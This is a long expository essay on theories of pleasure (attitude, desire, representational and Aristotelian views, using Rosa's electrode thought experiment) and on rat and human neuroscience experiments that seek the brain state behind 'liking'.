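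If several imperfect methods agreed, that would still be some evidence. So far, the evidence doesn't strongly favour any of the readings, and it is not yet certain that the effect they are meant to explain is real.

### Bramble's refrigerator and Heathwood's answer

Everyday life may provide better examples of unnoticed feelings. Daniel Haybron describes living with a refrigerator that whines. After a while the owner stops noticing the noise. When the compressor cuts out, the owner notices the glorious silence, and perhaps a headache, and realises that the noise had been unpleasant all along. Oliver Sacks describes a similar case involving pleasure. His patient had never given smell much thought until he lost the sense after a head injury. Without the smells of people, books and the city, his world was "suddenly radically poorer".

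Bramble uses these cases against attitude views, on which an experience is pleasant because of the person's favourable attitude towards it. The argument has two premises:

1. People sometimes have pleasant or unpleasant experiences of which they are entirely unaware.
2. Nobody can have an attitude towards a particular experience without being aware of it in some way.

If both are true, some experiences are pleasant or unpleasant although the person has no attitude towards them, and attitude views are false. Attitude theorists need Sacks's patient to have liked the particular smell he was experiencing, but he was not aware of experiencing it. A general liking for city smells, which he may have had, is not enough.

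An attitude theorist might say instead that an experience is pleasant if the person *would* want it once fully aware of it. Bramble answers that some experiences are pleasant partly because people are absorbed in them. For example, a dancer who stops to examine the joy of dancing may no longer feel it.

Heathwood (2017), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, accepts the examples but denies that the people in them are entirely unaware. The refrigerator's owner does not believe there is a noise, and might sincerely deny it after listening for one, but notices when it stops. Noticing a change in an experience requires some awareness of how it was before. Heathwood calls this weak awareness and thinks it is enough for an attitude, because the noise was bothering the owner all along, and to be bothered by something is to have an attitude towards it. A person who would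 not notice even the end of a sensation is *strongly* unaware of it, and Heathwood is tempted to say that such a sensation was never part of the person's experience.

Noticing that a sensation has ended is good evidence that someone was weakly aware of it, but weak awareness cannot consist in noticing this. Heathwood imagines a humming machine that keeps someone conscious. If the machine stops, the person loses consciousness just as the hum ends and never notices the silence, but was still weakly aware of the hum. Heathwood admits to not knowing how best to describe the underlying relation.

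Gradual changes are a harder test. Bramble points out that unpleasant experiences, like the aches of an ageing body, can develop too gradually for people to notice. Presumably they could fade the same way. If the whine faded over a month, the owner might never notice that it had gone, even though it was as unpleasant at the start as in Haybron's story. Heathwood can correctly reply that the owner *would* have noticed a sudden stop, but this makes it even clearer that the awareness is different from the noticing.

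Heathwood's reply blocks Bramble's argument as it stands, because each of Bramble's clear examples involves someone who notices a contrast. To refute Heathwood, Bramble would need a pleasure whose sudden end nobody would notice, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the pleasure had existed. Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, maintains that neither Heathwood's reply nor a different one by Feldman succeeds. *Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure and De Re Desires* (2021) defends an attitude view on other grounds, partly by developing an account of unconscious desires.

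Bramble's cases involve experiences that feel good or bad without the person realising it, so they support the possibility of felt but unnoticed pleasure, not the unfelt 'liking' that Berridge and Winkielman describe. But Heathwood's test suggests an experiment on the hidden faces, in which researchers would show a long run of happy ones, switch suddenly to neutral ones, and ask whether anything had changed. Shevrin and colleagues found their effect on mood only when the pleasant and unpleasant words changed places, which suggests that contrast might reveal an effect here too.

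### Moore and the life of a jellyfish

If there are pleasures that people don't notice, are they worth having? In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be content with a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without intelligence, memory or knowledge. Protarchus would not remember yesterday's pleasures, could not look forward to tomorrow's, and would not know whether he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a jellyfish or an oyster, and Protarchus has no reply.

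G. E. Moore quotes the passage in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and uses it against hedonism. He thinks it is plain that no one would aim for its own sake at a pleasure they never were and never could be conscious of. He concludes that pleasure without consciousness of it is worth little or nothing, so a hedonist must say that the good is *consciousness* of pleasure. He then argues that this is not the only good thing either.

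The argument is persuasive if "pleasure without consciousness" means pleasure that nobody feels. Unfelt 'liking' in a brain that had no experiences would seem to be worth no more than the movement of a clock. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a feeling can agree, because on that view unfelt 'liking' isn't pleasure.

But "conscious of pleasure" can also mean knowing that one is having it, and Moore does not distinguish this from feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using Block's distinction to reply that a pleasure can be phenomenally conscious, and valuable, while nobody is keeping track of it. Bramble similarly thinks the refrigerator's whine was bad for its owner before the owner knew about it. Sacks's patient lost something valuable when he lost the smells he had hardly noticed, and a reader absorbed in a novel does not waste the pleasure by not thinking about it.

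Much of what is bad about the life Socrates describes is that Protarchus would also lack memories, plans and understanding, which most people would miss even if every moment felt wonderful. This is a reason to doubt that pleasure is the only good, but not to doubt that unnoticed pleasure is good. If a jellyfish feels anything, it might enjoy warm water without knowing it, and the enjoyment would be just as pleasant.

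## The views that pleasure is an attitude or a representation

If a jellyfish does enjoy warm water, a feeling theorist can describe the enjoyment without mentioning the water, because an electric current could have caused the same feeling. Many philosophers think this leaves out something essential, because pleasure is always pleasure in something, or a sign of something. An imaginary case shows how their theories differ. Rosa sits in an empty room with an electrode in her brain. When a technician turns on the current, she feels a warm glow, smiles and says that everything is wonderful. Nothing else in the room or in her life has changed.

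### What is Rosa pleased about?

Fred Feldman holds that pleasure, like belief, is an attitude towards a state of affairs, meaning some way that things are or might be. A fan can believe that the Red Sox have won the World Series, and can also be pleased that they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman thinks all pleasures have this attitude in common, however much their objects vary. He can therefore agree with Sidgwick that no feeling is common to all pleasures. On Feldman's view, the sensations of sunbathing and drinking cold beer are both pleasant because people are pleased to be having them.

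The attitude need not feel like anything. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, reports being pleased about a Red Sox victory while feeling no pleasant sensations. Elinor Mason objects in *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) that pleasure with no feel is implausible, and suggests Feldman could say that the attitude has a feel of its own. This would require little revision to his view and would help explain why being pleased about good news usually feels different from merely believing it.

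On Feldman's theory, an electrode can't make Rosa pleased without making her pleased about something, just as a hypnotist can't make people believe without making them believe something. She may be pleased to be feeling the glow, in which case her pleasure is real and has a real object, though a meagre one. The current might instead make her pleased that the walls are white, or that she has won a prize, which she hasn't. Feldman allows that people can take pleasure in things that aren't true, although he has proposed giving more value to pleasure in things that are true. But if the current produces a glow and Rosa has no attitude towards the glow or anything else, she has no pleasure, and her smile is a marker of pleasure without the experience.

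The comparison with belief also causes difficulties. A baby at the breast seems to enjoy the milk without being able to think that milk is arriving. Adults can also take two different pleasures in the same state of affairs. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that enjoying a ride with someone differs from enjoying the thought that one is riding with them. A rider might enjoy the thought but find the ride cold and bumpy. Feldman could reply that the rider enjoys thinking but not riding, since he sometimes allows activities and sensations as objects of pleasure. But people can enjoy only the activities they are engaged in, whereas they can believe things about anyone, anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that Feldman has found a single attitude.

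### Wanting the sensation one has

Chris Heathwood explains pleasant sensations in terms of desire, a more familiar attitude. On his view, a sensation is pleasant because the person wants to be feeling it. This explains why pleasure has an opposite, since an unpleasant sensation is one the person wants not to be feeling.

The simple version needs repairs. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting still hurts. So the person must want the sensation for its own sake. Heathwood also imagines hunting down a sugary cereal he loved as a child and finding it far too sweet. He wanted that kind of taste for its own sake and now has it, but he does not want the particular taste in his mouth. With these repairs, the definition is:

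a sensation is pleasant at a given moment if and only if the person who has it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

To want that very sensation, and not just one of its kind, a person has to be directly aware of it.

Many people will object that we want the sensations of a massage because they are pleasant, not the other way round. Heathwood replies that people can still book a massage because it will be pleasant, meaning that they expect to want the sensations when they come. He accepts that if Jack, lying on the table, did not want those sensations, they would not be pleasant. That is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because the sensations' not being pleasant might be the reason Jack did not want them.

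Rosa therefore has pleasure if and only if she wants the glow for its own sake, no matter what caused it. The object of her pleasure is one of her own sensations, so the theory puts no condition on the room or the rest of her life. It allows pleasure without its proper object as readily as the feeling view does. It also gives an optimizer another way to produce pleasure, by changing what people want. If the cruise company could make its passengers want the vibration of the engines for its own sake, it could give them pleasure without paying for dinner.

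### The kind of desire that counts

The theory works only with the right kind of desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, borrows a case from Justin Gosling, who describes longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. He visits the acquaintance out of duty. Since he chose freely, he must in some sense have wanted the visit more than the walk, but in another sense he did not want it at all. Heathwood says that he had only a *behavioural desire* for the visit, which is a disposition to act to bring it about, while the walk *genuinely attracted* him.

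Genuine attraction is the kind of desire connected with pleasure. Heathwood is mainly concerned with well-being, but adds in a note that people take pleasure in something when they are genuinely attracted to it and believe that it is the case. Behavioural desire is not connected with pleasure in this way. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw, without seeing any reason to. A similar state that made him prolong every itch would not make his itches pleasant.

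Berridge's 'wanting' is closer to behavioural desire than to attraction, because it moves people to pursue things whether or not they like them. The match is imperfect, since Gosling probably felt little 'wanting' for his visit, and a craving can feel like very strong attraction. Heathwood describes a smoker who is trying to quit as wanting a cigarette with gusto. But his definition of pleasure concerns the sensation a person is having now, and a smoker may find the thought of a cigarette irresistible yet not want the taste at all at the first puff.

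Carruthers gives a milder example in his abandoned draft *Liking versus Wanting*. He plays a few games of solitaire as a break from writing, decides that this one will be the last, and then finds he has started another. By then he no longer enjoys the games, and winning does not promise to be enjoyable either. A company that judged its solitaire app by the number of games played would count these games along with the enjoyable ones, and redesigning the app to raise that number might well produce more compulsive games. To measure pleasure as Heathwood understands it, the company would have to find out whether players like the experience for its own sake while having it. If Rosa had a button like the one Bostrom's sponsor might press all day, her pressing it would likewise show only a behavioural desire.

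Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, doubts that even attraction is enough for pleasure. Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it, is in a bar watching a sport she used to enjoy. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, and when he agrees, she feels nothing. Her desire is of a kind that would normally bring pleasure, but depression blocks it. As Smithies tells the story, Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will begin to enjoy the game, so Heathwood could answer that she does not want the experience for its own sake. But if she did, Heathwood would have to deny that the game really attracts her, and the main evidence for this would be that she gets no pleasure from it. Smithies warns that if attraction means whatever desire always brings pleasure, then explaining pleasure by attraction is trivial. Heathwood needs another way to identify attraction, and words such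 as "appeal" and "gusto" don't quite provide one.

### Pleasure as information

On the representational view, pleasure has the function of representing something, so it can be wrong, just as a fuel gauge can be wrong about how much petrol is in the tank.

Schroeder (2001), in *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation*, argues that pleasure represents an overall gain in the satisfaction of a person's desires. Only desires for things for their own sake count. The gain is relative to a baseline, which Schroeder thinks is roughly an average over a stretch of the past that is neither very recent nor very distant:

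gain = desire satisfaction now − baseline.

Schroeder mentions a common trick for choosing between two plans, which is to toss a coin and notice whether the result pleases you. The trick works because pleasure is normally evidence of what people want. If the technician switched on the current just as the coin landed, Rosa would be pleased whichever side came up, and she wouldn't learn which plan she wanted.

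Suppose Rosa's desire satisfaction stands at 20 points, which is also her baseline. Her real gain is zero, but the current makes her feel as good as a gain of 5 points normally would, so her pleasure overstates the gain by 5. If she also wants to feel good for its own sake, and satisfying that desire is worth 2 points, her pleasure overstates the gain by only 3. The baseline gradually catches up with any steady level of satisfaction, so if the current stayed on for years, her pleasure would represent her life as getting better the whole time. That could be correct only if she kept getting more and more of what she wanted.

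Carruthers thinks that pleasure represents biological value. Carruthers (2024), in *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, gives the example of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure of its taste represents the strawberry as good, much as perception represents things, and makes eating more seem worthwhile. By value he means *adaptive value*, a contribution to inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. This is his answer to the objection that there are no values in nature for pleasure to represent, correctly or incorrectly.

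Carruthers's main argument, in *On Valence* (2023), is based on how pleasure guides choice and learning. He notes that people often imagine their options and choose the one that is most pleasant to imagine. They also come to value things more if those things turn out more pleasant than expected. Choosing and learning in these ways is useful to an animal because pleasure usually accompanies things that helped its ancestors survive and breed, such as food when hungry, or things that predict them. On the leading scientific accounts of representation, this is enough for pleasure to represent adaptive value, even in animals that have no concept of value.

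On either theory, Rosa's pleasure is real but mistaken. The current has satisfied none of her desires, except perhaps a desire for pleasure itself, and being in an empty room does little to help her pass on her genes. If Carruthers is right about learning, she may also come to overvalue the chair.

This gives an exact meaning to "pleasure without its proper object". If pleasure represents something, then it is itself a marker, and an electrode raises the pleasure without raising what it represents, much as the cruise company's cheek device raised smiles without raising pleasure. A perfect pleasure meter attached to Rosa would accurately measure her pleasure, but that pleasure would be an inaccurate marker of what it represents.

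However, Schroeder and Carruthers would sometimes disagree about which pleasures are mistaken:

| Pleasure | By Schroeder's standard | By Carruthers's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A hungry walker eats a ripe strawberry | Correct | Correct |
| A monk who cares more about his fast than anything else forgets the date and enjoys some soup | Mistaken | Correct |
| A dieter who wants only a sweet taste enjoys a sugar-free sweet | Correct | Probably mistaken |
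| Rosa enjoys the current, having wanted nothing of the kind | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Schroeder's standard is closer to what most people would call a proper object, because it depends on what the person cares about. Hardly anyone thinks the dieter's pleasure is incorrect. But the evidence for his theory is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds very little support in neuroscience for the claim that pleasure carries information about people's desires. Carruthers can explain why evolution would have produced a signal of adaptive value, but a machine that gave people only pleasures that were correct by his standard would take away many of their favourites.

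### Moods about nothing and pleasure in the wrong place

Pleasant naps and diffuse good moods, which do not seem to be about anything, are a problem for all these theories. They are hardest for Feldman, because someone dozing on a sofa could be pleased that the afternoon is free but need not be thinking about the afternoon at all. Heathwood's definition concerns only sensations, and he can say that the dozer wants the drowsy feeling.

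Carruthers replies that moods are about the world in general. A depressed person looks at a blue Mediterranean sky and thinks "Meh!" To a cheerful person, nearly everything seems good, and that itself seems good. This describes Rosa well, since she says that everything is wonderful, and she may well find the blank walls charming. It is less convincing for someone dozing with their eyes shut, though Carruthers could say that their body seems good to them. He challenges his opponents to find a mood that his theory can't handle this way. But if he can always propose another target, no mood could count against the theory.

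The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that pleasure is a welcoming stance that can attach to whatever comes along, or to nothing. If the brain has to construct the link between a pleasure and its object, as the experiment in which people tried drinks after hidden smiles suggests, it may sometimes make no link, and the person is just in a good mood. Bad feelings can also attach to the wrong thing, as when a man whose shoes pinch loses his temper with a colleague. A belief that it is raining can't turn into a belief that the bus is late, so if pleasure can shift from one object to another, it is less like belief than Feldman thinks.

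Smithies holds that pleasure always has a target, but gives an example in which the target is not what triggers the pleasure. In it, a person has a neural quirk that causes pleasant sensations in their toes whenever they imagine that it will rain. The thought of rain triggers the pleasure, but the person takes no pleasure in the rain.

Feldman and Carruthers are mainly concerned with what a pleasure is about, but a pleasure about the right thing can still be a response to something else. Suppose the technician lets Rosa's friend Mina into the room and keeps the current on only while Mina is there. Rosa's pleasure may be about Mina, and it will begin when Mina arrives and end when she leaves. If Mina is good company, the pleasure may be correct by the standards of Schroeder and Carruthers, but with the current on, Rosa would have enjoyed a dull visitor just as much.

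### Enjoyment as a way of doing something

An older tradition ties a pleasure even more closely to its object. It began as a reply to Plato, who thought that pleasure is the perception of a return from some lack to a healthy state, as when a thirsty person drinks. To explain the pleasure of a beautiful sight, he supposed that people also have lacks they do not notice. Schroeder's theory is a modern relative of Plato's.

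Aristotle rejected the view that pleasure is the filling of a lack, because seeing and thinking can be pleasant when nothing was missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that pleasure arises when an animal uses a capacity that is in good condition and nothing gets in the way. He also held that each activity has its own pleasure, which strengthens that activity and interferes with others. Someone who enjoys chess concentrates better on the game, but will play worse if a favourite song comes on in the next room. A general-purpose pleasure from an electrode would not strengthen one activity over another.

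Gilbert Ryle adapted Aristotle's account. For Ryle, to enjoy gardening is to garden wholeheartedly, with an inclination to garden and no contrary inclination. On this view, the technician can't give Rosa the enjoyment of tennis without the tennis, just as nobody can supply a walk's briskness without the walk. The current might make her sit in the chair wholeheartedly, but then she would be enjoying sitting. It might also make her imagine a tennis match so vividly that she enjoyed imagining it.

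On this view, an optimizer has to supply an activity along with the enjoyment, but it can choose one that is easy to provide. For example, a fruit machine can hold a gambler's attention for hours. Ryle can deny that this is enjoyment if the gambler also wants to stop, because that wish conflicts with the inclination to play. But if the gambler has no such wish, Ryle has to call it enjoyment, even if the gambler feels only a craving for the next spin.

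Critics have found simpler counterexamples. John Stuart Mill objected to tying pleasure to how well a capacity works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his objection with bad smells. Of two bad smells, the one that a person's nose registers more precisely may well be the worse. People in a lazy mood can also feel very content while doing nothing well. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi has found that people often report enjoyment when an activity completely absorbs them. This gives Aristotle some support, but it does not show that absorption and enjoyment are the same thing. Gosling argued that Ryle and his followers had neglected the most important cases, such as being pleased at something and being in a good mood. The tradition describes the enjoyment of gardening and chess well, but it poorly describes the pleasure of hearing that a friend's operation has gone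 well.

### Desire, representation or command

Carruthers thinks that the desire theory gets the order of explanation backwards. In his account, someone who considers a swim imagines it, and the brain responds to the imagined swim with some degree of pleasure. The desire to swim consists partly in that pleasure, so explaining pleasure by desire would be circular.

Carruthers also argues that people can't desire what they know they already have. He adds that enjoying something now can't mean wanting it to continue, because people take pleasure in finishing an unpleasant job without wanting the job to go on. The second point does not affect Heathwood, who requires only a desire about the present. He answers the first with the example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When someone suggests that he would like it in the garage, the miser says that he wants it right where it is,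 because the rain will clean it for free. Whether or not "want" is the best word, people can clearly favour something that is already happening.

So the charge of circularity is the more serious one, but it depends on Carruthers's theory of desire. That theory will not cover everything that moves people to act, since 'wanting' can occur without any expected pleasure. Carruthers treats such urges as separate from the pleasure in a desire, and Heathwood also sets them aside when he says that only attraction matters. Carruthers and Heathwood disagree about whether attraction explains pleasure or pleasure explains attraction, and cases like Barbara's somewhat favour Carruthers.

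A compromise might seem possible. Perhaps the feel of Rosa's glow represents something as good, and the glow is pleasant because she wants to have it. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that nobody can consistently hold both views. The argument concerns representationalism about experience, the theory that how an experience feels consists entirely in what it represents:

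1. If the theory is true, people can't attend to their experiences themselves, only to what those experiences represent. Someone who tries to attend to the experience of tasting honey just attends harder to the sweetness of the honey.
2. If an experience is pleasant because its subject wants that very experience, the subject must be directly aware of it.
3. So a representationalist can't explain pleasantness by a desire for the experience.

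The representationalist might reply that Rosa could want the glow without being directly aware of it, by believing that she has it. Kinakin finds it implausible that feeling good could consist in believing that one has what one wants. The argument also applies to views on which pleasantness is a representation but desires explain why it motivates people or is good for them. It does not undermine Schroeder's view, because a state can represent that someone's desires are being satisfied without consisting in a desire for that state.

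The first premise is the easiest to doubt. A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses seems to notice a change in their own vision rather than in the furniture. Representationalists have answers to such cases, but people are unreliable observers of their own experience, so it would be rash to rely heavily on what they find when they attend to honey.

On another view, Rosa's pleasure is not mistaken, because it is a command, and a command can't be false. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, argues that a pleasant experience commands its subject to get more of it. If so, the current gives Rosa a command to get more of the glow, though obeying it might waste her time. Carruthers objects that an unpleasant experience would then command its subject to get less of it, so people who come across a gruesome accident should look away, yet many of them stare. But their curiosity may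 be stronger than the command. Carruthers's other evidence is better. Pleasure seems to depend on different brain areas from those that plan and start actions, which one would not expect if it were an instruction to act.

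## What experiments say about the brain state behind pleasure

Claims about which brain areas pleasure depends on come largely from experiments that give rats sugar and very small injections. An identity theorist needs these experiments to identify N itself, not just areas related to pleasure. So far they have ruled out some candidates, including dopamine release, once the favourite, and they suggest that N involves a whole circuit, but they have not yet identified N.

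### Causing and coding

Scientists often say that a brain area "mediates" pleasure. Smith, Mahler and colleagues distinguish three things this can mean in *Hedonic Hotspots*. The area may *code* pleasure, so that its activity rises and falls as pleasure does. It may be a *sufficient cause*, so that stimulating it increases pleasure as long as the rest of the brain is working. Or it may be a *necessary cause*, so that normal pleasure disappears without it. An area that codes pleasure need not cause it, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it.

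| Claim about a brain area | How researchers test it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its activity codes pleasure | Record the activity while pleasure changes | The activity may follow a cue or a movement instead |
| Stimulating it increases pleasure | Apply a drug, light or current | The drug may spread, or may change behaviour without changing pleasure |
| Normal pleasure needs it | Damage or silence it | The damage may disturb other areas |

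The best experiments on neural coding change the pleasure and keep the stimulus the same. Neurons in a rat's ventral pallidum fire rapidly when the rat tastes sugar and very little when it tastes a solution three times as salty as seawater, which rats normally reject. Smith and colleagues report that after hormone injections make rats short of salt, the rats lick their lips at the same solution, and the neurons can fire at least as fast as they do for sugar. Since the solution hasn't changed, the firing must reflect how much the rats 'like' it. But the firing could still be a result of 'liking', and only an intervention can show whether the pallidum helps to cause 'liking'.

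### Two hotspots

Researchers fit a thin tube into an anaesthetised rat's brain. After the rat has recovered, they inject a tiny drop of a drug through the tube and use the taste reactivity test to see whether sugar produces more 'liking' reactions than usual. The drop spreads, so they also need to know how far it acts. Many neurons make a protein called Fos when a drug affects them, so slices of the brain show a dark patch, or "Fos plume", around the injection. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* (2013) discusses the limits of this mapping. When the drug is an opioid, it may not have acted directly on the neurons that make Fos, and opioids excite some neurons in the accumbens and inhibit others. A plume therefore shows roughly where the drug had an effect, but not what it did to the neurons there.

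Susana Peciña and Berridge used this method to map the nucleus accumbens with DAMGO, a drug that stimulates one type of opioid receptor. In a site of about one cubic millimetre, about a seventh of the accumbens, the drug tripled or quadrupled the number of 'liking' reactions to sugar. Smith and colleagues estimate that the human site would be a little under a cubic centimetre if it scales with brain size.

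In a "coldspot" further back, the same drug reduced 'liking' of sugar. Yet according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, injections anywhere in the surrounding region, including the coldspot, made rats eat two to eight times as much as before. A researcher who measured pleasure by the amount eaten would have missed both the hotspot and the coldspot.

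The ventral pallidum also has a hotspot, at its rear end. Anandamide, a natural brain chemical similar to the active ingredient of cannabis, also increases 'liking' in the accumbens. Injecting the pallidum with bicuculline, which blocks the inhibitory chemical GABA, makes rats eat as much extra food as injecting it with DAMGO does, but never increases 'liking', even in the hotspot.

| Site | Approximate size | Drug | 'Liking' reactions to sugar |
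|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | 1 mm³ | DAMGO | Three to four times normal |
| Nucleus accumbens | 1.6 mm³ | Anandamide | Twice normal |
| Ventral pallidum, rear | 0.8 mm³ | DAMGO | Twice normal |
| Ventral pallidum, rear | The same site | Bicuculline | No increase |

The bicuculline result is a problem for defining N as "activity in the hotspots". Two drugs stimulate the same cubic millimetre and make the rat equally keen to eat, but only one makes the rat 'like' the food more. So N must be a particular kind of activity, and "activity in the ventral pallidum" doesn't specify which kind.

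Smith and colleagues give further reasons to think that such drugs do more than make rats move their mouths. The drugs increase a set of coordinated reactions while reducing signs of disgust. The salt experiment also supports this, since neurons in the pallidum tracked the value of the taste rather than the details of the movements.

### A circuit and a new hotspot

Smith and Berridge then tested the two hotspots together. They injected DAMGO into the accumbens while blocking opioid receptors in the pallidum with an injection of naloxone. The naloxone cancelled the increase in 'liking'. It also shrank the Fos plume in the accumbens, which suggests that signals travel between the sites in both directions. But the rats still ate as much extra food as they would have without the naloxone.

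This rules out the simplest candidate for N, opioid receptor activity in the accumbens. The receptors there had plenty of DAMGO, but 'liking' did not increase. The result doesn't quite rule out the firing of accumbens neurons, because the naloxone reduced that too. But if firing at one site depends on activity at another, it makes more sense to look for N in the circuit that includes both.

Raising 'liking' above normal seems to require several hotspots to be active together, and blocking one is enough to prevent it. Ordinary 'liking', by contrast, survives damage to most of the brain areas that researchers have tested, including removal of the entire cortex. The only exception known when Smith and colleagues wrote was the ventral pallidum, where damage makes rats react to sugar as though it were bitter. So opioid activity in every hotspot at once may make a pleasure unusually strong, but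 it can't be common to all pleasures if ordinary ones occur without it.

One human patient may have lost pleasure in a similar way. After a drug overdose damaged part of the ventral pallidum on both sides of his brain, he reported a depressed mood, no more cravings for drugs, and no pleasure from alcohol. He also gained 20 pounds, whereas rats with pallidum damage stop eating. Nobody knows how much of his pallidum died or whether the damage included the hotspot, so the case is suggestive at best.

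Murata and Berridge found the newest hotspot in 2026 in the olfactory tubercle, where opioids, orexin and muscimol each nearly doubled 13 rats' 'liking' reactions to sugar. They also looked for effects elsewhere in the brain by comparing six rats that received DAMGO in the new hotspot with six that received an inactive fluid. Fos rose by 212 per cent in the pallidum's hotspot and by 175 per cent in a hotspot in the orbitofrontal cortex, as one would expect if the hotspots work together.

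However, the researchers checked 22 brain regions. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, about one region should show an effect by luck (22 × 0.05 = 1.1), and five showed one. After correction for the number of comparisons, only part of the ventral tegmental area, where many of the brain's dopamine neurons are, was clearly significant. The accumbens hotspot showed no clear change. This is some evidence for a network of hotspots, but the naloxone experiment is better evidence because interfering with one site changed what another could do.

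The muscimol result may matter more to an identity theorist. Muscimol mimics GABA, so it generally quietens neurons, yet it increased 'liking' at least as much as the other drugs. Murata and Berridge suggest that the tubercle's neurons normally suppress activity in other areas, including the pallidum, and that quietening them lifts this suppression. If so, quietening the tubercle is one way to produce pleasure, and a meter that measured pleasure by the amount of firing there would show a decrease when pleasure increased.

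### Reading the brain from the face

All these results depend on facial expressions, because researchers count a site as a hotspot when stimulating it changes a rat's expression. Researchers have therefore used the expression to choose which brain activity to measure, even though brain activity seemed to be the better marker because it is closer to pleasure. If lip-licking sometimes goes with something other than pleasure, the hotspots may be sites for that other thing. An N meter based on them would then repeat the errors of lip-licking, and the errors would be harder to see because a reading from deep inside the brain looks more authoritative than a facial expression.

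Rats without a cortex still make normal facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes, so researchers who rely on those reactions will conclude that the cortex adds little to 'liking'. They may be right. But if pleasure has to reach the cortex before anyone feels it, they will reliably find the brain systems that produce unfelt 'liking' and miss the part that makes it felt.

This kind of circularity can be harmless. People first judged heat by touch, and trusted early thermometers because they mostly agreed with touch. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, because thermometers that worked on different principles agreed with one another, and their readings helped people explain why touch is sometimes wrong, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. A brain measure could likewise come to be trusted over facial expressions if several independent methods supported it.

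The methods do have to be independent. Suppose researchers misjudge one brain site in five when they go by faces, and also one in five when they go by people's reports. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, both methods will be wrong about only one site in 25. If the same thing causes both errors, both methods could still be wrong about one in five, however many reports the researchers collect.

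### How dopamine passed for pleasure

Scientists long mistook dopamine for the brain's pleasure chemical, as *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) recounts. The evidence seemed to support them. Rewards and cues for rewards activate dopamine neurons, and people and animals seek out drugs that raise dopamine, such as cocaine. In the 1970s the psychologist Roy Wise also found that rats on a dopamine-blocking drug gradually stopped pressing a lever for food, much as undrugged rats do when the lever stops delivering food. The drug seemed to have taken the pleasure out of eating.

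Experiments with electrodes seemed to confirm this. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to send a pulse of current to certain parts of their brains, and this led to the idea of "pleasure centres".

Dopamine had therefore passed a version of all three tests, for coding pleasure, increasing it and being necessary for it. But most of the tests measured pursuit. When Berridge's group counted facial reactions instead, they found that dopamine made no difference to 'liking'. The earlier experiments were careful and had found a real cause, but they relied mostly on pursuit as the shallow marker of pleasure, so the deep marker they identified was a cause of 'wanting'.

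If the cruise company had acted on this mistake and bought a dopamine meter in 1980, it would have been following good scientific advice, but its passengers would have queued eagerly for things they barely enjoyed. Their eagerness would have seemed to confirm that the meter worked.

Facial reactions could turn out to be as misleading about pleasure as pursuit was. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who spent years mapping what he called the fear system in rats, now says that the name was a mistake. As Berridge reports, LeDoux thinks the system detects threats and organises defences, that animals may do both without feeling anything, and that only people's own words are good evidence of an emotion. By the same argument, hedonic hotspots would be sites for accepting food, which an animal might do without feeling pleasure. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain what other people feel either,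 so demanding certainty about rats is a double standard.

Berridge is right that a lack of proof is no reason to assume that rats feel nothing. But we have better evidence about what other people feel than about what rats feel, because other people's brains are more like our own and they can answer questions. That is a good reason to check the hotspots in people.

### Asking people

Reports can help because they don't depend on lip-licking. If a drug reduces both a rat's 'liking' and the enjoyment people report, two very different markers agree. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, scanned people who had received naloxone or a placebo before viewing erotic pictures and symbols of money. Naloxone reduced the pleasure people reported from the erotic pictures more than it affected their response to money. It also reduced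 activity in several brain areas, including the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens. This reduction in activity came when the reward arrived, not while people were waiting for it, as one would expect if opioids contribute more to 'liking' than to 'wanting'.

Other studies give less clear support for a link between opioids and pleasure. Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023), in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, note that in some human studies blocking opioids seems to affect motivation more than pleasure. In *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* (2025), neither naloxone nor the opioid fentanyl changed brain responses while people played for money. The researchers suggest that small sums of money don't engage the brain's opioids, and that food, sex or company would be a better test. They may be right, but if every negative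 result is blamed on the choice of reward, no result can count against the theory. It would help to specify in advance which rewards should involve opioids. Meeting a basic bodily need can't be the only criterion, since *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) reports that music engages them too.

Naloxone also reaches every opioid receptor in the brain, so it can't show which site matters. To find out, researchers need to stimulate or silence a small area in someone who is awake and can talk. A few patients have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Kragel and colleagues mention one result from such patients, in which stimulation near the middle of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, made people express more positive emotion. Researchers don't yet have human maps comparable to the rat maps.

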